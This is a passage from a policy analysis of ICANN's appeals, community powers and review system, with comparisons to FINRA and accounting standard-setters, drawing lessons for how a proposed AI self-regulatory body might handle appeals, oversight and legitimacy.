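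| Test | Did the decision contradict ICANN's mission or policies, or rest on missing or false information? | Was the treatment fair? | Did the board, an officer or the staff break the articles or bylaws? |
| Who decides | The board | An official appointed by the board | Three arbitrators |
| Best result | A new decision | A settlement or a critical report | A binding finding of breach |

A party requesting reconsideration must normally file within 30 days of the decision and keep its argument to 25 double-spaced pages. The ombudsman gives an opinion and a committee of directors makes a recommendation, but the full board can ignore both. It must decide within 135 days. The process is an inexpensive way to correct a staff error, but it is poorly suited to challenging something the directors wanted to do.

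ICANN's ombudsman can see internal records but can't issue orders or support a lawsuit. The board sets the office's budget and decides whether to renew the ombudsman's term, which is initially two years. Dismissing the ombudsman requires a three-quarters vote of the board, so the ombudsman's job is more secure during a term than when the term is up for renewal.

In an Independent Review Process (IRP), the claimant and ICANN each pick an arbitrator, and those two pick the third. ICANN pays the administrative costs, but each side pays its own lawyers unless the panel finds the loser's case frivolous or abusive. An emergency arbitrator can suspend a decision while the claim is pending. The bylaws call for a ruling within six months of the claim and exclude disputes over country domains, IP addresses and protocol numbers.

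### What the 2016 reform changed

The Independent Review Process (IRP) had little effect in ICANN's first decade. ICANN's *Answers to Recurring Questions Regarding the Independent Review Process* records only one request by June 2010, the .xxx case. A law review article, *A Constitutional Solution for Internet Governance* (2012), called weak accountability ICANN's "most pressing institutional problem".

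Under the old rules, arbitrators had to ask whether the directors had a conflict of interest, took reasonable care to get the facts and used independent judgement. A board could pass that test and still break the bylaws. ICANN also treated the rulings as advice. ICANN's *Appeals Mechanisms* reports that, during the negotiations over the end of US supervision, commenters asked for binding rulings that would judge what ICANN had done instead of whether it had acted in good faith.

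They got most of this in the bylaws of May 2016. Arbitrators now examine the facts afresh, can review the actions of staff as well as the board, and must take earlier rulings into account. A claimant can ask a court to enforce the panel's decision. But a panel may not replace the directors' reasonable business judgement with its own.

The more important limit is on remedies. According to BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen*, a panel's finding that ICANN broke its rules is binding, but the panel's power to remedy the breach is much narrower. A panel usually can't award a domain or cancel a contract. After Namecheap won its case over price caps, the board acknowledged the findings and reimbursed the company's costs as the panel had directed. But ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) describe the panel's recommendations as non-binding, and the board was still considering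 them in November 2024, almost two years after the ruling.

The reform also relied on a standing panel, a pool of at least seven trained arbitrators who would hear every case. ICANN's bylaws had called for one since April 2013, but in March 2019 its chief executive was still asking participants how to choose the members (Marby (2019), in *Independent Review Process Standing Panel*). A seven-person group was set up in February 2022 to nominate candidates (ICANN (2022)), and the board approved a list in January 2024. ICANN named twelve arbitrators on 23 September 2024, more than eleven years after the bylaws first called for the panel (ICANN (2024)). Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*, notes that one was African, the rest were European or North American, and none came from Asia or Latin America.

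The delay slowed down the choice of arbitrators. It also meant that for eight years nobody could hear an appeal against an IRP ruling, because under the 2016 bylaws those appeals go to the full standing panel.

An AI body that has to create its own appeals panel after it opens will probably take years, because few organisations are quick to appoint people who can rule against them. ICANN's record supports this fairly well, since its first review system was years late. Congress could avoid the problem by barring the body from imposing penalties until the panel's members are appointed. If a body filled its panel on schedule without such a rule, that would be evidence against the prediction.

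### What claimants won

Arbitrators decided at least fifteen cases on their merits between 2010 and 2022, judging by the rulings ICANN has published. Other cases ended in settlement, withdrawal or dismissal. ICANN won five of the fifteen, including cases that Booking.com and Vistaprint brought over similar names. Claimants won these ten:

| Claimant and subject | Filed | Ruling | Months | Did it get what it wanted? |
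|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM Registry, .xxx | June 2008 | February 2010 | 20 | Yes, in 2011 |
| DotConnectAfrica, .africa | October 2013 | July 2015 | 21 | No; a rival runs it |
| Dot Registry, .inc, .llc and .llp | September 2014 | July 2016 | 22 | No |
| Gulf Cooperation Council, against .persiangulf | December 2014 | October 2016 | 22 | Yes; the domain never launched |
| Corn Lake, .charity | March 2015 | October 2016 | 19 | Yes, after a new review |
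| Dot Sport, .sport | March 2015 | January 2017 | 22 | No; a rival runs it |
| Asia Green IT, .halal and .islam | December 2015 | November 2017 | 23 | No; the board refused both in 2018 |
| Amazon, .amazon | March 2016 | July 2017 | 16 | Yes, in 2020 |
| Afilias, .web | November 2018 | May 2021 | 30 | Not by 2023 |
| Namecheap, price caps | February 2020 | December 2022 | 34 | No |

The median for all fifteen cases was 20 months, more than three times the bylaws' target. The two slowest of the ten were the two filed after the reform.

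Lawyers' fees are the main expense of an appeal. Afilias described its .web case as a "multi-million dollar arbitration". A winner may recover its share of the arbitrators' fees, but that share is small compared with the lawyers' fees.

Arbitration is so expensive that people mainly use it when they have a strong case and a lot of money at stake, so their high success rate of two-thirds doesn't mean that ICANN gets most of its decisions wrong.

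### .africa

ICANN's rules required an applicant for .africa to have the support of at least 60% of Africa's national governments. ICANN received two applications in 2012, one from DotConnectAfrica, founded by Sophia Bekele, and one from ZACR, a South African registry backed by the African Union's executive commission. The commission had written in support of DotConnectAfrica in 2009 but withdrew its support in 2010.

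1. In April 2013 GAC gave consensus advice against DotConnectAfrica's application. A board committee accepted the advice in June and stopped the application.
2. DotConnectAfrica filed an IRP in October. The following May, the panel told ICANN to freeze its work on the rival application until there was a ruling.
3. On 9 July 2015 the panel ruled that the board had accepted the advice without looking properly into how GAC reached it. It recommended that ICANN resume evaluating the application, and it ordered ICANN to pay the cost of the arbitration.
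4. The board accepted the ruling a week later. Domain Mondo (2015) published ICANN's explanation, which stressed that the ruling "does not represent a final decision about anything".
5. In February 2016 the evaluators failed the application because it didn't have enough valid government support.
6. DotConnectAfrica sued in California. The courts eventually let ICANN go ahead, and .africa entered the root in February 2017 with ZACR as its registry.

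The lawsuit never reached a trial on Bekele's allegations of staff misconduct. ICANN required every applicant to promise not to sue it. During the arbitration, DotConnectAfrica cited that promise to argue that the IRP was its only forum and that the ruling should therefore bind ICANN, and the panel agreed. When the company then sued anyway, the California courts applied judicial estoppel, which stops a party from winning on one position and then adopting the opposite one. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2021.

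DotConnectAfrica got its remedy when ICANN followed the panel's recommendation and evaluated its application properly. The application failed a requirement that had been in the rules from the start. But ICANN had required applicants to give up the right to sue in exchange for a process that can't award damages and didn't examine most of the alleged misconduct. That is a gap in the appeals process, even if DotConnectAfrica would have lost .africa anyway.

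### Dot Registry

Dot Registry, a small American company, applied for .inc, .llc and .llp, which are named after types of US business. It wanted to sell names only to businesses registered as those types, and claimed priority over its rivals on behalf of that community. The evaluators gave it low scores. The company asked for reconsideration, and a board committee refused.

In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled for Dot Registry by two to one. They found that the committee had never properly checked whether ICANN's staff and the evaluators had followed the bylaws, but they declined to grant the company priority. ICANN reimbursed about $235,000 in costs and hired consultants to examine the scoring. The consultants reported in 2017 that the staff had not improperly influenced the scoring, and the scores stood. Other companies now run .inc and .llc.

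Dot Registry got an investigation by consultants whom ICANN had chosen and paid, whereas DotConnectAfrica got a fresh evaluation. The consultants may well have been right, but a new panel of evaluators would have been a better test of whether the scores were fair.

### .web

Investors have long seen .web as one of the few new domains that could compete with .com. Nu Dotco won it at auction in July 2016 with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, then turned out to have put up the money in exchange for the rights to .web. Afilias, the runner-up, complained that the secret deal broke the rules of the application round and the auction.

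That November, ICANN's board decided to put off the question. In 2018 ICANN's staff began preparing a contract with Nu Dotco, although nobody had ruled on the complaint. Afilias filed its IRP in November of that year. It says it learned of the board's decision only in June 2020, weeks before the final hearing.

The panel ruled on 20 May 2021 that ICANN had broken its bylaws by leaving the complaint undecided while the staff moved towards a contract. It did not disqualify Nu Dotco or give .web to Afilias, because it thought the board should decide first. Göran Marby thanked the panel in ICANN's *WEB Independent Review Process Update* (2021). In a statement that Lox reposted on a forum (*Verisign statement on .web IRP decision*), Verisign pointed out that Afilias had asked the arbitrators to cancel the auction and award it the domain, despite their limited powers.

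Afilias then asked the panel for an additional decision and an interpretation of its ruling. The panel unanimously called the request "frivolous" and made Afilias pay ICANN's legal fees for it, according to CircleID's *IRP Panel Sanctions Afilias* (2021). In April 2023 the board finally decided the original question and found that Nu Dotco had not broken the rules. Altanovo, a company formed from what remained of Afilias, began a new challenge within weeks, according to Murphy's *web delay likely after Verisign rival files ICANN appeal* (2023).

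Nearly seven years after the auction, no customer could buy a .web name. The delay did Verisign little harm, since a domain that might compete with .com stayed off the market. The arbitrators had a good reason not to make the board's decision for it, but they could have set a deadline. The board had already avoided the question for nearly five years, and without one it took almost two more to answer.

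### Bekele's warning

In March 2026 Bekele used these and other cases to argue that AI governance should not copy ICANN (CircleID). In Bekele's account, the claimants in these cases won but got no meaningful remedy. Bekele wants an AI institution to have a forum that can examine the conduct of staff as well as the board's decisions, protection against procedural traps like the one in the .africa lawsuit, a lasting public record of the evidence, and a real voice for developing countries.

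The table above supports about half of this. Five of the ten winners did not get what they wanted, but four did, which is more than the article suggests. Some of the details also need correcting:

- Bekele writes that ICANN "still denied" the applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. What it denied was priority, and an applicant without priority could still compete at auction.
- Bekele describes .persiangulf as a case that a panel dismissed in January 2026 after learning that the claimant, a Bahraini company, had dissolved in 2018. But the claimant over .persiangulf was the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab states, and it won in 2016. The description seems to fit GCCIX, a Bahraini company that applied for .gcc.
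- The 2016 bylaws already let arbitrators review the staff's conduct, which meets part of Bekele's first demand. DotConnectAfrica's case came too early to benefit.

The central complaint still holds after these corrections. Arbitrators who can only send a decision back depend on the people who made it to reconsider, and those people often reach the same result again. Sometimes they are right to, as they probably were over .africa, but a claimant can't easily tell whether they reconsidered fairly or just refused to change their minds.

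If an AI body has an appeals panel of this kind, many claimants who win their appeals will probably still not get the decision changed. The evidence for this is moderate, because it comes from only ten cases at one organisation. The prediction would prove too pessimistic if an AI body usually changed its decision after losing an appeal. A simple improvement would be to give the body a short deadline to decide again, after which the appeals panel would make the decision.

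### The Empowered Community

Each appeal deals with a single decision. For larger failures, the 2016 reform created the Empowered Community, a non-profit association with five members: the groups for generic domains (GNSO), country domains (ccNSO) and IP addresses (ASO), the users' committee (ALAC), and the governments' committee (GAC). The association has no staff or property and exists only to use its powers over ICANN.

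| Power | Members that must support it | Most that may object |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole board | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director picked by the nominating committee | 3 | 1 |
| File a reconsideration request or IRP as a community | 3 | 1 |

A group that picked a director can remove that director by a three-quarters vote. The Empowered Community can also inspect ICANN's records. The board needs the community's approval to change the fundamental bylaws, which include those on ICANN's mission and on appeals.

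Governments lose their vote only when the other members challenge a board decision that followed GAC's consensus advice. GAC can then only advise, and any threshold of four members drops to three. Without this rule, governments could push the board into a decision and then help block a challenge to it. The rule covers removing the whole board only if an IRP panel has already found that the board broke the bylaws by following the advice.

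The Empowered Community formally appoints directors every year, which is routine. Its other uses have been few:

- **2017.** ICANN asked to move reconsideration requests to a new board committee, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed Fundamentals Bylaws Changes* (2017). The community approved.
- **2024.** ICANN wanted to stop rejected applicants for its $220 million grant programme from appealing. Its first proposal would also have made it easier to exempt other programmes in future. Registries, registrars and trademark lawyers, who rarely agree, all objected. ICANN cut the proposal back to the grant programme alone.
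- **May 2024.** During the same dispute, members of the GNSO's council discussed a community IRP, for which ICANN would have had to pay both sides' costs. They did not start one.
- **June 2025.** ALAC petitioned the other members to challenge the board's decision to delay an accountability review. They had 21 days to respond. None supported the petition and the ccNSO objected, so it failed.

*ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) calls the ALAC petition the first attempt by any group to use the community's powers against ICANN.

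The powers may have been used so little because they deter the board from doing anything that would provoke their use. The grant dispute supports this explanation, because ICANN retreated when it saw that it might not get approval. The powers may instead be too hard to use. The GNSO's council, for example, postponed its vote on the ALAC petition until August, although the deadline was 10 July. But the ccNSO thought ICANN already had too many reviews, and the petition would have failed even if the rule had required only two supporters.

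In 2024 ICANN needed approval for its plan, so a lack of response would have blocked it. In 2025 it was the petitioners who needed approval, and a lack of response let the board's decision stand. Because busy volunteers often don't respond, the power to withhold consent seems to restrain ICANN's board much better than the power to punish it.

The trademark lawyers filed their reconsideration request over the grant programme alone, and it failed because the board's committee said they had only speculated about future harm. Susan Payne, who represents them on the GNSO's council, said they had asked other groups to join them, but "no one had the finances to do it".

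If outside participants can remove an AI body's board by joint vote, we should expect them almost never to do so. The evidence is moderate, since it covers ten years at ICANN, which had no great scandal in that time. A removal over an ordinary policy dispute would count against the prediction. A right of consent over a few important changes, such as any rule that narrows the right to appeal, would be more useful to outsiders than the power to remove the board.

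### Reviews of the reviews

ICANN's bylaws now require the periodic reviews by participants that it first promised the Commerce Department in 2009. ICANN (2026) reported in February how many of the approved recommendations from the latest round of reviews it had carried out:

| Review | Approved | Complete | In progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and transparency | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Competition and consumers | 17 | 5 | 12 |
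| Database of domain owners | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Security and stability | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Total | 72 | 52 | 20 |

The 72% completion rate leaves out every recommendation that the board rejected, such as the one to name the registrars with the most abuse. Some of the completed work was also slow. In its May 2020 report, the accountability team recommended that ICANN finish carrying out the previous team's recommendations. ICANN did not complete this until February 2024, according to its *Recommendation 2*.

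The competition review has the worst record, and its timing matters most. It was meant to assess how the 2012 round of new domains had affected consumers. Two months before opening the next round, ICANN had finished fewer than a third of the review's approved recommendations. Most of the rest involved surveys and data collection, which would have been more useful before the new rules were final.

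The next accountability review was due in 2024. The board deferred it that April, and ICANN's *Organizational Effectiveness Committee Activities Report* (2025) shows it still on hold at the end of 2025. In 2020 the board also approved a trial review of ICANN's whole structure. Participants spent years on its terms of reference, and the board ended the project in May 2025 before the review began (ICANN's *Pilot Holistic Review (PHR) Project*).

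Participants disagree about whether cutting back reviews is a loss. ICANN's group for internet providers opposed the cuts, calling reviews "the only practical accountability mechanisms remaining" (ISPCP (2020)). The ccNSO wanted a pause because the constant reviewing had become a vicious circle. Both have a point, since reviews that pile up unfinished work don't hold anybody to account, but neither does letting the board postpone its own review indefinitely.

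The board responded with a review of the review system itself. ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026), published in June, proposes an accountability review every five years, a separate review of ICANN's structure, and other reviews on demand. A new committee would first settle the topics, and at least five of ICANN's supporting organisations and advisory committees would have to endorse them. If the committee can't agree on any topics, "the scoping discussion may continue". The old system at least had a fixed date, whereas under the new one disagreement could delay a review without anyone having to take responsibility.

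Any AI body that reviews itself is likely to build up a similar backlog, because writing a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out. The evidence is reasonably good because it covers four reviews, though one of them has no backlog. An outside auditor who came on a fixed date and made only a handful of recommendations would probably achieve more. The worry would be misplaced if an AI body regularly carried out one review's recommendations before the next review began.

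### An appeal path for an AI regulator

Thomas has the most specific plan for appeals in an AI SRO. If a developer contested a violation, the staff would first try to settle the case. If that failed, the case would go to a formal decision, which the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. Only the board could remove its own members.

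The first appeal resembles reconsideration at ICANN, since an organisation's own board judges its work. The later appeals are stronger than ICANN's Independent Review Process. If the statute follows securities law, the supervisor could cancel a penalty, so a developer that won would be less likely to be left without a remedy. But the supervisor answers to the president, so a developer in favour at the White House might do better on appeal than one that isn't. The main protection against that is the final appeal to a court.

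Three appeals in a row could also take longer than a model stays current, so the model's status during the appeals may matter more than the final ruling. ICANN's emergency arbitrators can suspend a decision if waiting would cause harm that no later remedy could repair, the claim raises serious questions, and the balance of hardship clearly favours the claimant. The same test could work for AI, where it would usually stop a developer from releasing a model's weights during an appeal, because released weights can't be recalled.

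The plan does not cover appeals by anyone who thinks the SRO was too lenient. Suppose a body reviews 100 safe models and 100 dangerous ones and gets 10% of each wrong, so it refuses 10 safe models and approves 10 dangerous ones. Every developer with a refused model then appeals to a panel that also makes mistakes 10% of the time, independently of the first decision. The panel approves 9 of the 10 safe models, but it also approves 9 of the 90 dangerous ones that the body had rightly refused, which raises the number of dangerous models on the market from 10 to 19. Real appeals would differ in many ways, but the bias toward approval would remain as long as only developers can appeal.

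Several other people might have reason to complain:

| Who | Likely complaint | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | The SRO treated a competitor too leniently | It may only want to delay the competitor |
| A company that runs open-weight models | The supervisor refused to clear a model | It isn't a member of the SRO |
| A developer's safety officer | The SRO ignored a failed test | Fear of losing the job |
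| A hospital or bank that relies on a model | A suspension cut off its service | It can't see the evidence |
| A public interest group | The SRO approved a dangerous model | Secret evidence, and no injury to show |

Public interest groups would have the hardest time appealing in court. Federal courts hear cases only from people with a concrete injury, and fear of a future catastrophe usually doesn't qualify. ICANN's trademark lawyers met much the same objection. But this constitutional limit doesn't apply to agencies, so Congress could let a wider range of people appeal to the supervisor.

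ICANN's bylaws treat the Empowered Community as harmed by any action that an Independent Review Process can review, so ICANN can't dismiss its claim for lack of injury. ICANN must also pay the Community's lawyers. The weakness is that three of the Community's five members must agree before it can act. An AI statute could give the same right to a single public advocate with a security clearance, a fixed budget and access to the test results. The advocate could appeal against an approval within days, before the model's release.

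Without such an advocate, nearly all appeals in an AI SRO will probably come from developers, and its staff will learn to expect an appeal when they refuse a model but not when they approve one. ICANN's record only partly supports this, because companies brought nearly all of the IRPs but some were challenging the approval of a rival. The prediction rests more on who can see the evidence and afford a lawyer. It would be shown wrong if people outside the industry regularly challenged approvals and won.

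## The dispute over multistakeholder governance and its alternatives

People who have spent decades around ICANN draw opposite conclusions from its record. Milton Mueller, who once fought its management over elections, wrote in a 2025 book that running the registries through non-state actors "now seems clearly preferable to the alternatives", according to Georgia Tech. Leibovitch (2025), a longtime participant in ICANN's groups for individual users, called ICANN "a shining example of what not to do" on one of their mailing lists. They disagree partly because Mueller compares ICANN with governments, while Leibovitch compares it with other ways to combine governments and industry.

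### The case for ICANN

ICANN's simplest argument is that the internet works. *The Multistakeholder Model* (2024), an ICANN fact sheet for a UN review, points out that the network is still open, secure and interoperable, and that the DNS coped with the surge in traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic. It says only that this success is "partially credited" to multistakeholder policymaking. *Linking Governance and Performance* (Lee, 2008), a dissertation on ICANN's first decade, found no major breakdown of the DNS since ICANN took over, and credited ICANN with replacing informal understandings between operators with written agreements.

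Mueller puts more weight on independence from states. The Internet Governance Project's *New book declaring independence in cyberspace* (2025), a summary of the book, credits ICANN with insulating the registries from geopolitical power struggles. The best-known example is ICANN's refusal to cut off Russia's domains. Mueller gave a lesser-known example in a 2024 keynote that the Internet Governance Project published. A US law on reporting cybersecurity incidents would at first have covered the root servers, registries and registrars. ICANN asked for an exemption because it didn't want one country to regulate a global system, and officials seemed receptive.

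The .xxx and .amazon disputes count against this claim, since ICANN's board gave way to governments for years in both. ICANN seems better at refusing to disrupt domains that already work than at approving new ones that governments dislike. An AI body might find it easier to defend a model that hospitals already use than to approve a new one over officials' objections. But this inference rests on only a few cases, and the export controls on Anthropic's models show that the US government will also force released models offline.

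The remaining argument for multistakeholder governance is that outsiders could take part in ICANN from the start, whereas only states vote in a treaty organisation. Anyone could attend a meeting and criticise the board, and in 2000 some of the critics won seats on it. Participants later spent two years writing the accountability reforms that became ICANN's bylaws.

Mueller concludes that people should consider industry self-regulation and transnational bodies for AI before assuming that states must be in charge, because governments often turn technologies into weapons or use them for surveillance. This is hard to reconcile with Mueller's view that a global AI body would have no leverage. The two views are compatible only if the non-state arrangements are modest, such as networks of experts whose judgements companies choose to trust. Such networks could spread good practice, but they couldn't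 stop a developer that ignored them.

### ICANN and Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. She identified eight features that lasting arrangements have in common. LaHatte (2016), in *Principles for Designing Accountability*, suggested them as a possible measure for ICANN's accountability reform. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, says that ICANN puts several of them into practice, but gives each only a line. ICANN's record allows a fuller check:

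| Ostrom's principle | ICANN's record | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Contracts settle who may run or sell domains | Good |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Countries set rules for their own domains, but .org got a standard contract over its users' objections | Mixed |
| Most users help make the rules | Anyone can comment, but registries and registrars can block a policy | Mixed |
| Monitors who answer to users | Compliance staff answer to ICANN's management | Weak |
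| Graduated sanctions | Private warning, breach notice, termination | Good |
| Cheap, accessible dispute resolution | Arbitration can cost millions of dollars | Poor |
| Higher authorities accept self-government | The US has since 2016; some governments still object | Mixed |
| Nested layers | Regional address registries and country domains handle their own affairs | Good |

ICANN does fairly well on Ostrom's structural principles and badly on the ones that protect ordinary users. Harré counts the power to remove the board as a graduated sanction, but Ostrom's sanctions apply to users who break the rules, not to the people in charge.

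It is also doubtful whether the DNS is the kind of resource Ostrom studied. In a fishery, it is hard to keep people out, and each fish one crew catches leaves one fewer for the rest. ICANN can easily keep a company out of the root, and looking up a name doesn't stop anyone else from doing so. Harré's other example, the Maine lobster fishery, fits much better. Crews there defend their territory by warning offenders, then interfering with their traps, and finally excluding them. The crews also lose their living if the lobsters disappear. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* explains that users develop successful institutions themselves. At ICANN, the companies that sell names have far more say than the people who buy them.

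The abstract of *Design Principles for Global Commons* concludes that Ostrom's design principles need changes before anyone applies them to global resources or the risks of new technologies. In AI, the gap between rule-makers and everyone else would be wider than at ICANN, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who have never built a model. Self-government works because the people who write the rules suffer if the rules fail. A body run only by developers might look like self-government in Ostrom's sense, but it would lack this feature.

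### What the critics object to

Lu Heng, who runs the company LARUS, argues in CircleID that ICANN wrongly treats attendance as a mandate: "A stakeholder is affected by a decision. A principal authorizes one." ICANN's March 2026 meeting had 2,195 participants, but the average session had 47 people in the room, and nobody had elected them to speak for internet users.

The objection matters most when ICANN bargains on behalf of people who aren't there. Cohen (2024), a critic of the .com price rises, notes that the .org registry pays its technical supplier $1.50 per name each year, while Verisign charges more than $10 for .com. By Cohen's estimate, the difference costs domain owners over $1 billion a year. Those owners haven't authorized anyone at ICANN to negotiate a price for them. A defender could reply that no global electorate exists, so Heng's standard would rule out any global body that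 isn't made up of states. An AI regulator created by Congress would have a mandate from American voters, but it would face Heng's objection in every other country where its decisions took effect.

Other critics say that formal equality hides unequal resources. The groups aren't formally equal either, since governments and the users' committee have no votes on the GNSO's council, although ICANN claims in its fact sheet that all groups "have equal say". *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) reports interviews with 467 directors, staff and participants about inequalities of influence. On a scale from 0 to 3, 48% gave the highest score to the advantage of people with advanced English, and 40% to that of richer regions. About 91% of respondents from richer countries had advanced English, compared with 69% from poorer ones.

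The interviews covered five categories (language, region, race, age and gender), but not money. At ICANN, only participants with enough money can attend every meeting or pay for arbitration. In an AI body, those with less money would also have less access to secret test results and to the computing power needed to repeat a test. Public funding for travel would do little about either problem, so critics would need their own laboratory or the right to use the regulator's.

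Mueller himself objects to the word "multistakeholder". In the keynote, he said that nobody used it when ICANN was founded; people spoke of "privatization". The internet community adopted the word between 2002 and 2005, during the UN summits, because it appealed to governments and campaign groups. It also obscured the fact that private people were making public policy while governments only gave advice. The label leaves open who makes the decisions, and Mueller said any organisation can now claim it: "Just invite lots of people to your party."

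Mueller prefers to call ICANN "self-governance" by non-state actors. That term describes the role of governments more accurately, but it also leaves unclear who governs whom. Registries govern themselves when they write rules for registries, but not when they write rules for domain owners.

AI bodies will probably use the word "multistakeholder" in the loose way that Mueller dislikes, because consulting people is much easier than giving them votes. The EU's code of practice already fits this pattern, since its many drafters have no continuing vote. A better description of any proposed body would list who can propose a rule, who can block it and who can overrule the developers. This prediction would be wrong if most bodies that called themselves multistakeholder gave groups outside industry and government enough votes to change results.

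### How participants and outsiders rate ICANN

The most detailed survey of opinion about ICANN is Jongen and Scholte's *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), which measured people's confidence in the organisation. In 2018 and 2019, they interviewed 529 people involved in internet governance. A parallel survey, from 2017 to 2019, covered 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society from six countries and from international organisations.

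| Group | Sample | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN's staff | 132 | 3.11 out of 4 |
| ICANN's board | 30 | 3.00 out of 4 |
| Participants in ICANN | 305 | 2.45 out of 4 |
| Others active in internet governance | 62 | 2.18 out of 4 |
| Political and social leaders | 860, of whom about half gave an opinion | 1.70 out of 3 |

Confidence in ICANN is highest among the people who run it. Insiders rated ICANN 2.54 overall, compared with 3.14 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers write technical standards, and 1.50 for the UN's International Telecommunication Union. Leaders who had an opinion ranked ICANN fifth of fourteen global institutions, well behind the World Health Organization but just ahead of the World Bank.

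Companies that sell domain names scored ICANN at 2.45, hardly more than civil society's 2.39. If the industry had fully captured ICANN, one might expect these companies to rate it higher. This is only weak evidence against capture, because a company can dominate an organisation and still find it slow and annoying. The survey also missed people who had given up on ICANN and left, so the participants' score is probably too high. The interviews took place before the attempted sale of .org, so the scores don't reflect reactions to it.

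Of the inequalities that participants noticed in ICANN, only the gap between richer and poorer regions was connected with their confidence in it. Confidence depended mainly on how accountable people thought ICANN was, or at least the two rose together. Each step up in that rating went with about 3.6 times the odds of greater confidence. The cause could run in either direction, since people who already trust an organisation may judge its accountability generously. Jongen and Scholte conclude that insiders who dislike inequality are still unlikely to insist on reducing it.

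An AI body's staff and members will almost certainly trust it more than outsiders do, so it shouldn't treat their approval as evidence that it works. Equally high ratings from independent safety researchers would be much better evidence. The body would also need wider support than ICANN has. Half of the leaders in the survey had no opinion of ICANN, and it has managed well enough despite that. But AI already worries most Americans, so an AI regulator could not expect to get so little attention.

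### Whether the DNS would have worked anyway

The DNS worked through voluntary cooperation before ICANN existed. Lee argues that a larger internet needed something firmer. That may be right, but arrangements other than ICANN could also have supplied written agreements.

Much of the work that keeps the DNS running also happens outside ICANN's policy process. The IETF writes the standards, and independent organisations operate the root servers. Leibovitch credits the technical committees within ICANN, which rely on experts more than on bargaining between interest groups. Lee found something similar and called it "technical capture", where technical experts greatly influence policy, largely unnoticed. Van Eeten and Mueller (2013), in *Where is the governance in Internet governance?*, criticise researchers for studying a few formal global institutions as if they were all of internet governance.

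Networks agree on how to route traffic to one another without any equivalent of ICANN. Mueller (2019) treats this as "networked governance", in which operators cooperate without a central authority. Routing has kept working, so not every part of the internet needs a central body. But the comparison with ICANN is limited, because a shared list of names needs a single keeper and routing doesn't.

The DNS and internet routing have also been slow to improve. *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation* (Voelsen 2019) found that engineers had mature solutions to security problems in both, but that nobody could get them adopted widely enough. ICANN had not solved this problem for the DNS. Voelsen thinks ICANN lacks the legitimacy to impose rules beyond a narrow technical area and should be limited to that area.

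A small calculation shows how little the smooth running of the DNS proves. Suppose it had a 95% chance of working if ICANN's design was a real help, and a 90% chance if any competent caretaker would have done. Someone who began with no preference between these explanations should now give the first a probability of

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90} \approx 51\%.$$

The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever success was likely either way. ICANN's refusal to disconnect Russia is better evidence for its design, because a body under one government's control might well have agreed to do it.

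If AI catastrophes are rare anyway, years without one will be weak evidence that a regulator's rules work, though the regulator will be tempted to take credit for them. It would learn more from cases where it and an outside tester examined the same model, or where a developer changed a dangerous model because of the regulator's findings. Years without a catastrophe would be stronger evidence if similar models that the regulator didn't oversee had caused serious accidents during the same period.

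### FINRA: from private club to government partner

FINRA's history goes back to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which largely left stock exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers.

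According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private bodies' rules and penalties, change the rules and enforce the law itself. Most brokers didn't have to join the association until 1983. Even then, SEC supervision didn't prevent every failure. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police dealers on its own Nasdaq market, who had been keeping trading costs artificially high.

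FINRA avoids one of ICANN's worst faults, because someone outside the organisation can change a bad rule or cancel a penalty. Its members can't block a rule that the SEC is determined to impose. But this arrangement adds approvals and delays, and it makes FINRA depend on the SEC, whose leaders the president can dismiss. The courts seem to accept the arrangement for now. FINRA changed its procedure after the 2024 ruling on expulsions, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected the brokerage firm's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

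The same article says that FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI version might begin with a handful. FINRA can expel a small broker without much effect on the market or its own budget. An AI body couldn't expel a leading developer so easily, so the comparison with FINRA probably makes an AI body look stronger than it would be.

The Cato commentary suggests splitting the job among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set common minimum standards. Specialist supervisors would be harder to fool, but a general-purpose model can pose both risks, so it would need several reviews. No existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk that a model escapes human control.

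An AI SRO's powers will likely move gradually to its supervisor, probably faster than FINRA's did. The evidence for this is fairly good, because courts demand strong supervision and Congress would be much more likely to respond to a serious failure by adding supervision than by giving the SRO more freedom.

### Accounting: rules without an industry vote

In 2001, after the SEC withheld recognition, the body that writes international accounting standards reformed its board. Gadinis describes how the board's members began to work full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards.

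This avoids the worst features of ICANN's council, where companies vote on their own obligations. It also limits what a single government can do, although it doesn't remove outside pressure. During the financial crisis in October 2008, the European Union threatened to change a rule on its own. The standards board then skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets, which allowed them to report smaller losses. Regulators who can refuse to recognise a standard can make a private board more independent of industry, but they can also pressure it into changing its rules.

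The board only writes standards, so it relies on auditors paid by the companies they audit and on national regulators who may be lenient. The board can also be as slow as ICANN, having taken about twenty years to produce its full standard for insurance contracts. AI tests, unlike accounting rules, can't stay useful for that long.

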